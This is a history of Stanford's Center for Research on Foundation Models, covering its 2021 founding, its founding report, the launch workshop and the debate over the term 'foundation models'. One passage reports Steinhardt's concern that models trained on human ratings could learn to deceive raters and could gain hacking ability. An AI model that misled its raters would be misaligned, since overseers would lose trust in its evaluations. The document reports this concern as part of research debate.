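# The founding and early history of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models

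## Why Stanford set up the center, and who joined it (2020 to August 2021)

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is part of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) at Stanford University. The computer scientist Percy Liang has directed it since its public launch on August 18, 2021. Its members study and build foundation models, a term the center introduced that month. A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data at scale and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. The best-known examples in 2021 were large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict the next word or a missing one. The term also covers models of images, speech and other data.

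### BERT, GPT-3 and how they work

Two language models matter most to the center's origin: BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018, and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Both came from self-supervised training, in which the correct answers come from the training data itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the center's founding report, illustrates this with the phrase "I like ___ sprouts". The training program hides a word, BERT predicts it from the words on either side, and the program compares the prediction with the original text. Because nobody has to label the text, developers can train on as much of it as they can collect and afford to process. GPT-3 had the simpler task of predicting the next word from the ones before it.

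After this training, a model is good at filling gaps but not yet much use for a particular job. Fitting it to one is called adaptation. BERT was usually adapted by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, such as customer reviews labeled favorable or unfavorable. GPT-3 could also be adapted without changing the model, by putting examples in the prompt (the model's input). A user could type a few dates in American order, each followed by the same date in European order, then add one more American date and let the model continue the pattern. Researchers call this in-context learning. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, compared with 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2. According to Bommasani and colleagues, nobody had specifically trained GPT-3 for in-context learning or expected it to appear.

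By 2021 Google was using BERT in its search engine, and almost every leading language-processing system was built from BERT or one of a few similar models. Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from the field's acceptance of BERT, though the center's director says he changed his own mind after GPT-3.

### A skeptic and GPT-3

Liang's earlier research had given him reasons to doubt programs that work by guessing the next word. He had worked on semantic parsing, which turns an ordinary sentence into a logical formula that a computer can execute. Such a system handles only a narrow range of sentences, but people can inspect the formula to see why the system gave its answer. Later he worked on adversarial evaluation, which involves designing inputs that trick a model into errors, and found that language systems with good test scores could still be, in his view, deeply broken.

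Liang gave the fullest account of what changed in a June 2022 interview with Chris Potts, a colleague in Stanford's language-processing group (Potts, 2022, *Podcast episode*). He recalled that BERT had impressed him by raising scores on many standard tests, and GPT-2 by writing long, fluent passages about unicorns. "I would not have started a center based on BERT," he said, but GPT-3 was different because it was so general. Its developers had trained it to predict text, yet it could answer questions, summarize documents, translate, classify, and reformat dates, and it could pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

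He kept his old objections, saying in the same interview that he still found something missing in these models because their behavior emerges from the data instead of being built from parts known to be correct. But he had changed his mind about where the open questions were and how urgent they were. Potts had gone through a similar change when he set out to break GPT-3 with exercises in formal logic and found that it performed like a B+ student.

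### From copying GPT-3 to founding a center

HAI launched in March 2019 under two directors, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the former Stanford provost John Etchemendy, to connect AI research with the rest of the university. Stanford HAI's *2020–2021 Annual Report* (2022) reports more than 250 affiliated faculty from all seven of Stanford's schools. In that academic year, the institute funded work by 108 faculty members, took in $29.7 million and spent $19.8 million. It had already set up one specialized center, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in February 2020.

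Stanford HAI had also long worried about computing power. The *2024 HAI Annual Report* (2025) dates the proposal for a national AI research resource, a public pool of computing and data for academics, to the month the institute launched. In 2020–21, HAI distributed $2 million of Google cloud credits across 66 projects, with a limit of $100,000 a year per recipient. The credits could pay for many experiments, but would cover little of the cost of training a model like GPT-3.

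There are two accounts of how the center grew out of this setting. One begins on October 14, 2020, when researchers from OpenAI, Stanford HAI and several other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the discussion, which covered the surprising effect of scale, whether such a model understands language at all, disinformation, bias and the effect on jobs. The participants came from linguistics, philosophy, political science and communication as well as computer science. Stanford HAI's annual report for that year presents the center as a result of these discussions.

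Liang does not mention the meeting in his account. He remembers a quick conversation with Chris Ré, another Stanford computer scientist, in which he asked why Stanford should not train its own GPT-3 and what was stopping them. He describes the question as almost whimsical. In his written summary of the interview, *Percy Liang on CRFM's first and next 30 years*, Potts describes the idea more firmly, calling a GPT-3 clone the initial plan. The idea then went to Li, to the language researcher Chris Manning and to others at HAI.

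Liang says people were enthusiastic about the field, but it became clear that replicating GPT-3, however impressive, would not be enough. OpenAI already had the original. The group asked what a university could add that a company could not, and settled on the range of people on campus, such as economists, lawyers, political scientists and doctors, none of whom had to sell the result. The group still wanted to train models, but on a smaller scale. By June 2022 Liang was talking of about 20 billion parameters, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's size. He did not expect to compete with OpenAI or Google, but he thought a moderate scale was almost necessary for research on abilities that small models lack.

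The two accounts are broadly compatible. The October meeting raised the questions with HAI, and the exchange with Ré was the impetus to build something. Liang doesn't date that exchange, so it may have come before or after the meeting.

In spring 2021 he talked to people around the campus and found many who were already working on these models or wanted to. Bommasani and colleagues write that an informal community of students, faculty and researchers began in March 2021. From the beginning it included people who wanted to use the models in health care or law, and others concerned with ethics or economics. At first its use was practical, since someone in the medical school with a problem could meet someone in AI who might help solve it. The members also found that they did not understand one another's subjects very well, which was one reason for writing the founding report together.

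Because the center started slowly, people dated its first anniversary differently. When Potts interviewed Liang on June 13, 2022, he described the center as just past its first anniversary, counting from the spring recruiting. HAI celebrated the anniversary in August 2022, a year after the public launch.

### The case HAI made at the launch

Stanford HAI explained why it set up the center in its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). HAI expected foundation models to change how people build AI systems, with large consequences for society, and said that researchers who wanted to shape that change needed to experiment with the models and build new ones. Most could not, because the engineering skill and computing power were concentrated in industry, and companies often withheld the data and code outsiders needed to repeat their work.

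The complaint was fair. Bommasani and colleagues name Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Huawei, OpenAI and AI21 Labs as the places that built such models, with the nonprofit research institute AI2 as a notable exception. How much developers released varied from model to model. OpenAI had not released GPT-3 and let only a limited group of people query it. It had released GPT-2, but not its training text. Anyone could download BERT, but few academics could have afforded to train models of this kind from scratch.

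Bommasani and colleagues accept that academics can do some of their research with small models or with ones companies have already released. Performance often improves in a regular way as models grow, so researchers can use a small model in place of a large one to study differences of degree. They can't use it to study abilities that appear only at large scale, and as of 2021 they had seen in-context learning only in sufficiently large models. Released models are useful for finding defects such as bias, but fixing a defect may require a different design or a different kind of training, and testing that means training new models. This is the strongest part of the case for a center that builds models as well as studying them, but founding a center does not in itself give a university the computing power it lacks. Bommasani and colleagues expected the gap between industry's private models and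 those open to everyone else to stay large or grow.

In 2021, HAI promised that the center would provide open, easy-to-use tools for training and evaluating foundation models, and rigorous principles for using them, so that a more varied set of people could criticize and improve the models. The research would cover the technology itself, its uses in fields such as medicine, law and education, and its social effects, from economics and the environment to privacy and misuse. Etchemendy called the center "a home at Stanford for the open scientific study and development of foundation models" and said it would work with other AI researchers to establish professional norms for using the models.

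The other main reason for the center was to combine disciplines. Liang said at the launch that it would bring in economics, social science, law and philosophy alongside computer science. In a fifth-anniversary article by Stanford HAI (2024), he said the founders had thought that technologists and companies should not steer this revolution by themselves.

### The members

HAI announced that the center had more than 175 researchers in over ten departments. Other counts from the period range from 120 to 300, and the center's growth explains only part of the difference. Stanford HAI's report on 2020–21 gives "more than 120" faculty and students on one page and "200+" students, faculty and researchers on another. Liang told Potts in June 2022 that there were over 200 students, faculty and postdocs. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) gives a figure of more than 300 for two months later,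 counting people working on relevant research projects.

These numbers are best read as the size of a network, because most of the people already worked or studied elsewhere at Stanford, and many were doing related research before the center existed. The center hired its first few engineers only in the academic year after the launch.

Liang named four colleagues from outside computer science who had done much to shape the center's thinking:

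- Rob Reich, a political philosopher, studied the political economy of the models. He was interested in the ethical problems that arise when a few organizations control a technology that so many others depend on.
- Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist and the director of the Digital Economy Lab, worked with Liang on the models' economic impact.
- Dan Ho, of the law school, approached the subject from two sides. He considered how the law should treat foundation models, on copyright and privacy for example, and how lawyers might use the models for legal reasoning.
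- Russ Altman, who works in biomedicine, was discussing with Liang how to train models on biomedical data, for scientific discovery or for use in the clinic.

The contributions were at different stages. Liang spoke of collaborating with Brynjolfsson and brainstorming with Altman. There were also gaps, and when Potts asked about Jeff Hancock, a communication researcher whose group studies how ordinary people understand such technologies, Liang replied that Hancock would be a natural person to talk to. The colleagues Liang named from the first conversations, Ré, Li and Manning, all held posts in computer science. The wider membership joined later, but before the launch.

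### The first money

It is unclear how the center paid for its start. No budget for its first year appears to be public, and HAI's annual reports for 2020–21 and 2021–22 break the institute's income and spending into broad categories, with no separate line for the center.

Most of the evidence about the center's funding comes from after its founding. A disclosure in the founding report lists Google, Microsoft and the McGovern Foundation as funders of the center as of July 2022, and describes their funding as not directly related to the report. The McGovern money may have come through HAI. A grant list in Content Engine's *Foundation awards more than $9.7M to democratize data* includes $750,000 for HAI's priorities. It gives research on foundation models as one of three examples, without dividing the sum among them. On an undated page, Stanford CRFM thanks Google, the McGovern Foundation,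 Schmidt Futures and HAI for their support. It also credits several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with providing free access to their models, and Google, Microsoft and the company Together with providing computing power.

In August 2022, a year after the launch, a team under Liang won one of six Hoffman-Yee grants, the first sizable award that HAI publicly tied to the center's work. HAI funds the grants from a gift by the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee. HAI's annual report lists the award as $2.75 million for each team, but in the original announcement Stanford HAI (2022) gave that figure as the total for all six, or a little under half a million dollars each.

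## The August 2021 report and the launch workshop

The center's founding report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, came out in August 2021 alongside the launch announcement. More than 100 people wrote it, and it is about 200 pages long, including references. Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford PhD student who became its first author, told Potts in April 2022 that Liang had originally asked people in each area for one page on the problems they saw and how these connected to foundation models. Nobody kept to one page, and the drafts grew into a paper.

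Liang devised the structure, he and Bommasani coordinated the writing, and Drew Hudson made all the figures. The report has 26 sections, each with its own authors. The section on language has two, and the one on the ethics of scale has nine. Not every author holds every view in the report, so a claim in one section is best read as the opinion of that section's authors.

The sections fall into four parts:

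- **Capabilities** (six sections) covers language, vision, robotics, reasoning, interaction with people, and the philosophical question of whether such models can understand anything. Potts led the philosophical section, with help from the philosophers Thomas Icard and John Etchemendy. They concluded, tentatively, that it may be too early to rule out future models understanding language, especially if developers train them on more than text.
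- **Applications** (three sections) covers health care, law and education. Finance, music, agriculture and the natural sciences were left for others.
- **Technology** (eleven sections) runs from training, data and evaluation to security, safety and interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output.
- **Society** (six sections) covers inequity, misuse, the environment, law, economics and the ethics of scale.

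Bommasani credited the Stanford linguist Dan Jurafsky with observing that scientists usually describe a new way of working when it is ending, if at all. This group was trying to describe one near its beginning, so much of what it wrote was prediction.

### Emergence and homogenization

Bommasani and colleagues organize their argument around emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training rather than explicit design. Homogenization means that many applications come to rely on the same methods, and eventually on the same models. In their history of the field, both increased at each stage.

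| Stage | What emerges from training | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to do a task, learned from examples | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features of the data that help with the task | The design of the neural network |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Abilities such as in-context learning | The trained model itself |

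Before deep learning, specialists in image recognition wrote code to pick out useful features of pictures, and a program learned to classify the pictures from those features. Deep networks learned the features directly from raw pixels. With foundation models, developers can start from a network that someone else has already trained.

When the developer of a shared model improves it, everyone who builds on it can benefit, including people in fields such as medicine and law who have little data of their own. The model's defects spread in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues were most worried about the combination of sharing and emergence. Since nobody designed the model's abilities one by one, nobody has a full list of its abilities or faults, and widespread reuse spreads the unknown faults to every application. They called reducing this risk the central challenge in developing the models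 further.

A new example of emergence appeared that month in a 137-billion-parameter model that Google had built to write computer code. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, noted in *Import AI 263* (Clark, 2021) that its in-context learning improved in jumps as the model grew, while fine-tuning gave smoother gains. He thought this was useful but potentially worrying, because new abilities could arrive suddenly.

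The founding report uses "homogenization" in two senses, which *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education* (2021) distinguishes. In the opening section, the word refers to models and methods becoming alike. In the later section on the ethics of scale, whose first author was the philosopher Kathleen Creel, it refers to the same people getting the same bad outcome from one system after another. In education, the risk might be that many schools end up with one approach to teaching because their software comes from one model.

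A made-up case shows how the first kind can lead to the second. Suppose a base model's training text includes little writing by people who learned English as adults, and the model tends to treat their writing as confused. An employer adapts the model to screen cover letters, a bank adapts it to assess loan applications, and a clinic adapts it to sort patients' messages by urgency. Each system harms 10 percent of the people it handles by misjudging them. If three teams had built the systems separately and the errors were unrelated, all three systems would misjudge about one person in 1,000. If every error came from the base model, all three would misjudge the same 100 people in 1,000.

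Each system still has an error rate of 10 percent, so the employer, the bank and the clinic would see no change in their own figures. But a person whom the employer wrongly rejects can no longer expect a better result at the bank. Real cases would fall in between, because adaptation can remove some of the base model's errors and add others. A repair to the base model could also reach all three organizations if they adopted the corrected version.

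Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that organizations in this position had no automatic way to tell the model's developer what they had found. They proposed public reports, like the bug lists that open-source projects keep, so a developer could spot a common cause behind separate complaints. They also wanted companies to label adapted systems so people could trace a harm back to the base model.

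In 2021, it was an open question how often the same people fail everywhere, and the founding report called for research on it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data appears to make the problem worse. This supports part of the argument, because developers often train foundation models on the same public internet text, but sharing data is not the same as sharing a model.

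### The case for universities

The founding report's argument for a university role begins with incentives. Companies have good reasons to make models accurate, efficient and useful to paying customers, but much less reason to work on unprofitable problems. Bommasani and colleagues compare this with the drug industry's neglect of malaria, a disease of people who can't afford the treatments. Companies can also overlook costs that fall on others, such as lost jobs or damage to the public's sources of information. Universities exist to produce knowledge that everyone can use. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted scholars from outside computer science involved while developers were still designing a model, because an ethical audit comes too late to change much once a company has settled the design and release plans.

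This argument gives good reason to think academics would choose different problems from companies. It gives less reason to think companies would listen, and Bommasani and colleagues accept that industry makes the decisions about deployment. They thought universities could audit models and publish the results, build some models of their own, and set an example in how they built them. Most of the people making this case worked at a university themselves.

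Universities lacked the computing power to build foundation models. Bommasani and colleagues suggested that governments could pay for it as they had paid for the Hubble Space Telescope and the Large Hadron Collider, and saw HAI's proposed National Research Cloud as a step in that direction. Another possibility was volunteer computing, in which people lend their computers' spare capacity over the internet, as they had for Folding@home's protein simulations. Training a foundation model is harder to split up, because the machines must exchange large amounts of data and home connections are slow. The Learning@home project was trying to do it, but Bommasani and colleagues described the problem as unsolved.

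Stanford's experience suggests that more computing power alone would not have been enough. Bommasani told Potts that a team there had expected to reproduce GPT-2 quickly as a warm-up for GPT-3, but that it took six or seven months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, seemed to train properly. At 355 million, about one five-hundredth of GPT-3's size, some training runs became unstable and collapsed. Developers elsewhere had their own fixes but had mostly left them out of their papers. As of April 2022, the team was still working on the largest GPT-2.

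The founding report's forecast that the gap with industry would stay large or grow has been correct so far. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) reports that Princeton announced it would buy 300 H100s, a leading AI chip, in the same week that Meta announced it would buy 350,000. Academics with access to such chips typically had one to eight.

### The workshop of August 23 and 24

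Liang and Bommasani organized a two-day workshop that opened five days after the launch. The program (Stanford CRFM, 2021) has four sessions, each with a half-hour keynote by an outside speaker, shorter talks by Stanford researchers, and a panel discussion with a Stanford moderator.

Clark gave the first keynote, "What Has Happened, Where Are We Going, and Who Gets to Build Them", in the session on opportunities and responsibility. In a preview he published the same day, he described foundation models as part of the industrialization of AI, built by organizations that can put huge amounts of data, computing and engineering into one system. He saw them as evidence of large inequalities of power in AI development, which he proposed to remedy by increasing the number of groups able to work on them.

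Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, then said that when a technology becomes easier to use, adoption spreads and people find uses that nobody intended, according to notes by a listener, Schaeffer (2021), in *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models*. Schaeffer imagined everyone having a personal GPT-3 within perhaps five years, to run their email and their secret troll accounts. Dan Ho, of the law school, saw easy gains in making the law more accessible to ordinary people, but warned that the models did not always reason well about legal questions. The panel included Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Joelle Pineau, who helped run Facebook's AI research and taught at McGill University.

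The second session, on technological foundations, opened with Yejin Choi of the University of Washington and the research institute AI2. Her title compared academics to David and the builders of the largest models to Goliath, with the two competing on leaderboards, which are public rankings of systems by test score. The best guide to her argument is the abstract of a talk she gave under the same title a year later, though some of its results may be newer than the Stanford talk. In that abstract, *David V.S. Goliath*, Choi (2022) accepts that the largest models were winning on the leaderboards but points out that they still made nonsensical mistakes. She argues that smaller academic models could have an edge if researchers gave them commonsense knowledge or better algorithms for producing an answer after training.

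In one of her examples, her group used a large language model to generate commonsense knowledge and trained a smaller model on it. The resulting collection of facts was larger, more accurate and more varied than one that people had written. A small model can therefore do very well, but the researchers first needed access to a large one, so the example supports the founding report's call for access more than it supports doing without scale. The other talks in the session covered data for robots, mathematical theory and what BERT-style training teaches a model. One of the panelists was the Berkeley computer scientist Jitendra Malik, whose objections became part of the dispute over the term "foundation models".

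On the second day Slav Petrov, a research director at Google, opened the session on industry and applications by asking "Is Scale All We Need?" Schaeffer recorded two points, which together imply that scale is not enough. The first was that a working model depends on its data, training objective and many settings as well as its size, and that a company may have to compress it or store its answers in advance because the original is too big to use. The second was that enlarging a model does not give people the right means of controlling it, justify its decisions or keep users' expectations realistic.

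Erik Brynjolfsson spoke about economics, and Matei Zaharia spoke about cheaper training. Siddharth Karamcheti and Laurel Orr presented Stanford's toolkit for training language models. The panel that followed included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Thomas Wolf, who held the equivalent role at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and shares AI models.

The last session, on harms and society, began with Margaret Mitchell's keynote, "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI". James Zou of Stanford followed with a talk on anti-Muslim bias. Tech Brew's report on the workshop, *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021), describes a test in which researchers had GPT-3 complete a sentence containing the word "Muslims", and it produced violent language more than 60 percent of the time. Shelby Grossman spoke about disinformation, and Creel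 about homogenization. Angèle Christin, who studies communication, and Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell, joined the panel, which Rob Reich moderated.

Half of the 20 panelists worked at companies. Law, economics and philosophy were represented mainly through ten-minute talks by Stanford faculty and fellows, and only the panel on harms included scholars of communication or government. This was a rather conventional division of labor for a center that wanted people from these fields involved from the start of the design process.

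### What the discussion left open

The organizers had published ten questions in advance. One was how to do sound, reproducible science on models so large that nobody can run a full set of experiments. Choi's approach avoids some of the difficulty by using smaller models, and the Stanford toolkit was an attempt to make training more open, but neither solved the problem for the largest models. Eight months later, Bommasani told Potts that training runs above about 100 billion parameters still tended to fail partway through. When this happened with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, Google's engineers would go back to a saved copy, change the order of the data and try again. As far as Bommasani knew, nobody could train a model of that size without doing this, and nobody could afford enough experiments to explain why it worked.

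Another question was how to limit the centralization of power and spread the models' benefits more widely. Clark wanted more developers building them, and the founding report proposed public computing. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that widening access to the necessary resources could also increase the power of the few companies that control them, Tech Brew reported. Her objection applies most clearly to an academic program that rents its computing from Google or Microsoft. It has less force against a publicly owned facility, though even that would probably have to buy its chips from a large company. Bommasani and colleagues had noticed a related danger, that a developer could write its licenses so that data from every adapted version flowed back to it.

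The organizers also asked what the professional norms for releasing a model should be, a question the founding report had already addressed. Bommasani and colleagues reasoned that keeping models private would not stop a large disinformation campaign, because a government or well-funded group planning one could probably build its own model. They expected release to help mainly weaker actors, such as spammers, writers of fake reviews and students cheating on tests, and thought the benefits of letting many more people examine and use the models outweighed that harm. They also proposed staged access to models that companies would not release, with a neutral board choosing the outside testers so that nobody would lose access for reporting something unflattering.

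The first step of this reasoning fits poorly with another part of the same section, which says that only a few institutions could train the largest models. Some dangerous groups would surely have been unable to. Bommasani was less certain by April 2022, when a student asked how far to control access to the models and he replied that he had no clear answer. The center was still working on the question after Meta released its LLaMA model and members of Congress demanded an explanation. Stanford HAI's *How to Promote Responsible Open Foundation Models* describes another workshop on the subject, which the center held with Princeton.

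None of the ten questions was about whether to build the models at all. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, asked on Twitter whether "don't" was a possible answer and whether industry would listen if academia or government gave it. The founding report does have a few pages on when not to build. It rejects the excuse that someone else will build a worse version, but recognizes that one company's refusal achieves little if a competitor goes ahead, and that AI has no equivalent of medicine's oaths and regulators to hold everyone to the same rule. In *Reflections on Foundation Models*, published by Stanford HAI in October 2021, Bommasani and Liang wrote that the current trajectory was not inevitable. They wanted developers to stop collecting data indiscriminately and big technology companies to have less control over the models.

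## The dispute over the center's chosen term and its independence (2021 onward)

Bender had asked whether anyone should build the models at all. Much of the other criticism in August 2021 was about Stanford's name for them, "foundation models". In an AIhub discussion of the founding report, one researcher thought the term had caused most of the controversy on Twitter, and repeated an earlier tweet that if these were our foundations, they were "foundations of sand".

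Bommasani and Liang replied to the critics in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, which Stanford HAI published on October 18, 2021. The same day, the center posted several of the critics' essays on its website with a short introduction titled *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"*. Three of the essayists, Jitendra Malik, Jacob Steinhardt and Su Lin Blodgett, had been panelists at the workshop.

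### Choosing the name

The group first considered existing names and found a problem with each. "Large language model" left out models of images, proteins and speech. "Self-supervised model" described only the training method. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything interesting happened after pretraining. Most existing names also did not convey the care the group thought people should take in building the models.

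The new candidates included "base model", "platform model", "inframodel", "polymodel", "universal model" and "pluripotent model", the last named after stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue. The debate lasted several weeks and included a tournament between the candidates, open to everyone at the center. A conference biography published with Liang (2026), in *Marin*, credits Liang with coining "foundation model", but the account he wrote with Bommasani describes a group decision. They admitted that the term was not everyone's favorite even inside the center.

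The group liked "foundation" because builders lay a foundation first, and it is of little use until they build on it. It also has to be sound, since everything above depends on it. Liang told Tech Brew that the word did not mean the foundations were good, and that they were in fact shaky. The group rejected "foundational" because it suggested that the models provided fundamental principles. Bommasani and Liang pointed out that people talk about shaky foundations but would hardly call something "shaky and foundational".

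This distinction is easy to miss, and Bommasani and Liang acknowledged that many people found "foundational model" more natural. In ordinary English, calling something a foundation is usually a compliment. "Base model", which was on the center's own list, would have conveyed that the models are unfinished while sounding less like praise. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing, suggested a similar term, "large base models".

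### Malik and grounding

Malik made the most memorable objection at the workshop, calling the models "castles in the air" with no foundations whatsoever (Marcus and Davis, 2021, *Has AI found a new Foundation?*). His written version, *Response on "Foundation Models"*, is milder. He liked the idea of training large general models and then fine-tuning them, which his own group had helped to pioneer. In 2014 the group fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, to find objects in pictures.

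Malik disputed a claim he thought the name implied, that language models could be the basis for AI research as a whole, as logic and deep learning had each been in their time. He acknowledged that the Stanford group might not have intended so strong a claim. Malik holds the embodiment hypothesis, that intelligence develops as an agent senses and acts in an environment. Language models learn about objects such as cups from text, without ever handling them. They therefore lack what researchers call grounding, a connection between words and the world, and Malik expected them to be useful only in narrow settings without it.

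Bommasani and Liang agreed that grounding was important, and quoted Malik's list of what AI needs. They replied that foundation models could be grounded and that some already were. CLIP had learned from images paired with text, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT joined a language model to a neural network that predicted how physical objects behave. They also said that "foundation" described the model's role in an application, and that they didn't believe foundation models alone were the foundation of AI.

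The examples answer only part of the objection. CLIP and MERLOT learn from recordings and never act on anything, so they have some of the perception on Malik's list but none of the interaction. PIGLeT comes closer. The clarification about the word is more convincing, but Malik's misreading was understandable, because the center's workshop page had announced the beginnings of "a sweeping paradigm shift in AI".

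After more than forty years in the field, Malik also thought researchers invested too much in whatever was working and missed the next idea. Google, Facebook and Microsoft had good reason to bet on language models, he wrote, but academics should try many things.

### Marcus and Davis on reliability

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, took the word "foundation" literally. A programmer can write a word processor because the operating system underneath stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. They thought a foundation for AI should be able to take in new information, reason from it and extract the meaning of a text with similar reliability. Existing models could not, and Marcus and Davis saw no good reason beyond hope to expect that later ones would.

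Marcus and Davis cited several failures. When given a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. BERT completed "A robin is a" with "bird" but gave the same answer for "A robin is not a". Another model mistook an apple for an iPod because of a paper label stuck on it. Marcus and Davis also doubted that these models could convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner, because the models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to query a database.

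Marcus and Davis listed seven things they considered indispensable, including common sense, an up-to-date internal record of the state of the world, and the ability to represent human values. They accused the founding report of assuming that the missing abilities would somehow emerge. They also thought it gave oddly little attention to other work and, by their reading, never mentioned overfitting, in which a system memorizes superficial patterns in its training data. They agreed with Bender that exaggerated claims for these models "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research.

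Bommasani and Liang conceded the shakiness and did not address each failure. They suggested dividing the work along the lines of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Foundation models could do the fast part, proposing answers for formal methods to work through. They added that many people at the center were also skeptics, and that attention to these models need not displace other research.

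That last assurance was a hope, and Liang's own experience was some evidence against it. Eight months later, he told Potts that "all my attention" was on foundation models. If the director of a center that valued varied methods felt this pull, a doctoral student choosing a topic would have felt it too. The worry that foundation models would draw attention away from other methods has held up better than the predictions about the models' abilities.

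Marcus was still making those predictions in 2025. When Meta released Llama 4, his *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* cited a study in which language models fell far short on olympiad-level mathematics. Three months later, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The doubt about reasoning has therefore proved wrong. A DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard in 2024 had written proofs for a separate program to check, an approach similar to the mix of learned and formal methods that both sides favored in 2021. The 2025 systems worked in ordinary language instead. Malik's point about grounding is harder to judge from these results, because mathematics requires no contact with the physical world.

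### The earlier criticism of language models

Another group of critics objected that the technology already had a name. In December 2020 Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she and Mitchell had written with Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major. Google fired Mitchell two months later. The paper dealt with large language models' environmental impact, biases and tendency to produce fluent text without understanding it.

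Meredith Whittaker told Tech Brew that the new name was "an attempt at erasure", arguing that someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find the story of Gebru's firing. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, whom Marcus and Davis quote, called the name a brilliant PR stunt because it presupposed that the models would be part of any future AI.

Bommasani and Liang accepted that the new term could weaken or erase relevant history. They proposed to keep mentioning that history while using the new term, because "large language model" was wrong for a model of images or molecules. They also argued that the new term made the old criticism more serious, because it drew attention to how much else depends on these models. They did not intend "foundation model" to replace the older names everywhere.

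The two researchers were right that a wider category was needed. Tech Brew had to correct an article that had implied all foundation models were language models. Their answer to Whittaker was weaker, because their promise to supply context does not bind the companies and journalists who adopt the term. People still write about LLMs anyway, including critics of the models, so anyone looking for the earlier debate can find it under the words its participants used.

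Gebru and Bender declined invitations to the workshop. Mitchell accepted, but told the audience that her first instinct had been to refuse. One reason was how alike HAI's founding faculty were, which she remarked on while scrolling through the institute's list of people. She did not think anyone had intended to exclude others, but said that people who fail to examine their biases still signal who is welcome. The other reason was the center's effort to get computing power from industry, which she feared would do ethical and intellectual harm. She came because she respected many of HAI's researchers and thought the report and the workshop were more inclusive than the institute had been at its founding.

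Mitchell preferred to call the models support structures and wanted people to be the foundation. Bommasani and Liang moved partly toward this view in their reply. They listed people whom accounts of AI development usually leave out, from those whose writing becomes training data to the patients and students affected by the models. They called diversity necessary but not sufficient, but did not discuss who worked at HAI.

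### Three other commentaries

Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the founding report had picked the right two themes, emergence and homogenization, but should have taken them further. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021), he uses "emergence" more narrowly than Bommasani and colleagues do, to mean a change in kind caused by a change in amount, as when ice melts. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for example, had appeared with only a thirtyfold increase in model size. He expected hacking ability to emerge in the same way, and deception too, because developers increasingly trained models on human ratings and a model can get a good rating by misleading the rater.

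He thought homogenization made this worse, because a society that has built everything on a few models is slow to change them. He estimated that a new ability took six months to five years to go from its first signs to being everywhere, while institutions often took years or decades to respond. Bommasani and Liang thanked him but did not address deception in their reply.

Girish Sastry, a researcher at OpenAI, argued mainly that developers had many more choices than releasing a model or keeping it to themselves. His commentary had the clearest effect on the center's thinking. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) quotes this point and turns it into four questions about what to release, to whom, when and how. A developer might, for example, let outside researchers study a model's parameters on the developer's own computers, which allows deeper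 research than sending the model questions but still lets the developer see what they are doing.

*Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*, by Blodgett and Michael Madaio, both of Microsoft Research, objects to the promise of education "at scale" as well as to the uniformity of teaching described earlier. Free online university courses had come with the same promise, but most of the people who finished them were already well educated and lived in richer countries. Blodgett and Madaio also noted that parents and teachers can argue in public over a curriculum but would have little say in a model that a distant company had already trained. The founding report had called for involving people from outside computer science early, and this lack of say is a good reason to think that inviting professors would not be enough.

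### What lawmakers did with the term

Governments took up the term within two years. In April 2023 the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. In June the European Parliament added foundation models to its version of the EU's AI Act, defining them as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Most of that definition came almost word for word from the center.

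The center's members were also promoting the term. In a submission that same month to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, Stanford HAI (2023) cited the founding report and urged the government to invest in public evaluations of foundation models and in monitoring their supply chain. In October President Biden's executive order on AI introduced the term "dual-use foundation model". Its definition repeated the center's phrases about broad data and self-supervision, then added two conditions. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, and it had to perform well, or be easily made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

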